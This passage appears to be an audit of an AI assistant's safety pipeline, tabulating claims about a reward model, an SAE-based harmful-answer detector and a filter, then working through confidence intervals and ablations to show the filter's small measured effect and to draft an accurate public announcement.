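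| The reward model recognises harmful answers | None | Untested | Compare its rankings of the policy's answers with experts' rankings |
| The filter adds at least 2 points to the complete system | +0.5 (−1.9 to 2.9) | Unresolved | Repeat with at least two and a half times as much data |
| The detector does well on its own test | 95% correct, against 50% for guessing | Supported | Test it on cases from another source |
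| The detector catches most of the new system's harmful answers | The filter removed 0.5 of 20.5 points of harmful answers | Defeated | Label a sample of the system's answers and see which ones it misses |
| The detector is accurate mainly because of what the SAE learned | +1 point over the randomised version (−1 to 3) | Defeated | Use a harder test on which the randomised version does poorly |
| The SAE has features that track harmful intent | None that could tell | Untested | Change only the intent in pairs of prompts and see which features respond |

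The auditor planned four comparisons between versions of the new system. Correcting for all four would widen each interval to 3.0 points on either side, which would not change any of the verdicts.

Random rewards account for 5 of the 7 points that the reward-training stage adds, but the data do not establish that the information in the rewards contributes less than half. The contribution of the information minus the gain with random rewards is (80 − 78) − (78 − 73) = −3 points. This difference combines three scores and counts one of them twice, so if their errors are independent, its standard error is 2.1 points and the interval runs from −7.1 to 1.1. Because the interval includes positive values, the information could still account for slightly more than half.

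The filter's measured effect also depends on which systems are compared. The new system without reward training is the old system with the filter added, and it scored 3 points higher than the old system (0.6 to 5.4). The filter may help a weaker system more than a stronger one, but chance could also explain the difference, since the interaction is 80 − 73 − 79.5 + 70 = −2.5 points, with an interval from −5.8 to 0.8. The auditor had not planned this comparison and should treat it as a hypothesis for a new test.

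The detector's high accuracy and the filter's small effect can both be true because the two tests measured different things. The detector was 95% accurate on a test in which half the cases were harmful, so it must have caught at least 90% of the harmful ones. Without the filter, the new system gives harmful answers to 20.5% of prompts. Catching 90% of those would have raised the score from 79.5 to about 98, but it rose only to 80. Even the top of the interval for the filter's effect corresponds to stopping only 14% of harmful answers.

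The two tests therefore do not measure the same thing. The detector's test cases may be more obvious than the assistant's real harmful answers (a mismatch of population), or the company may have set the filter to block only when the detector is very confident (a mismatch of conditions). Running the detector on a labelled sample of the assistant's own answers, at the settings used in the detector's original test and in the filter, would show which explanation is right. This should come first, because more runs of the complete system would measure the filter's small effect more precisely without explaining it.

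Until then, the company could accurately announce: "Our new assistant gave no harmful answer to 80% of test prompts, up from 70%. Without the reward-training stage, the score was 73%. We do not yet know how much the reward model's judgments or the filter contributed."
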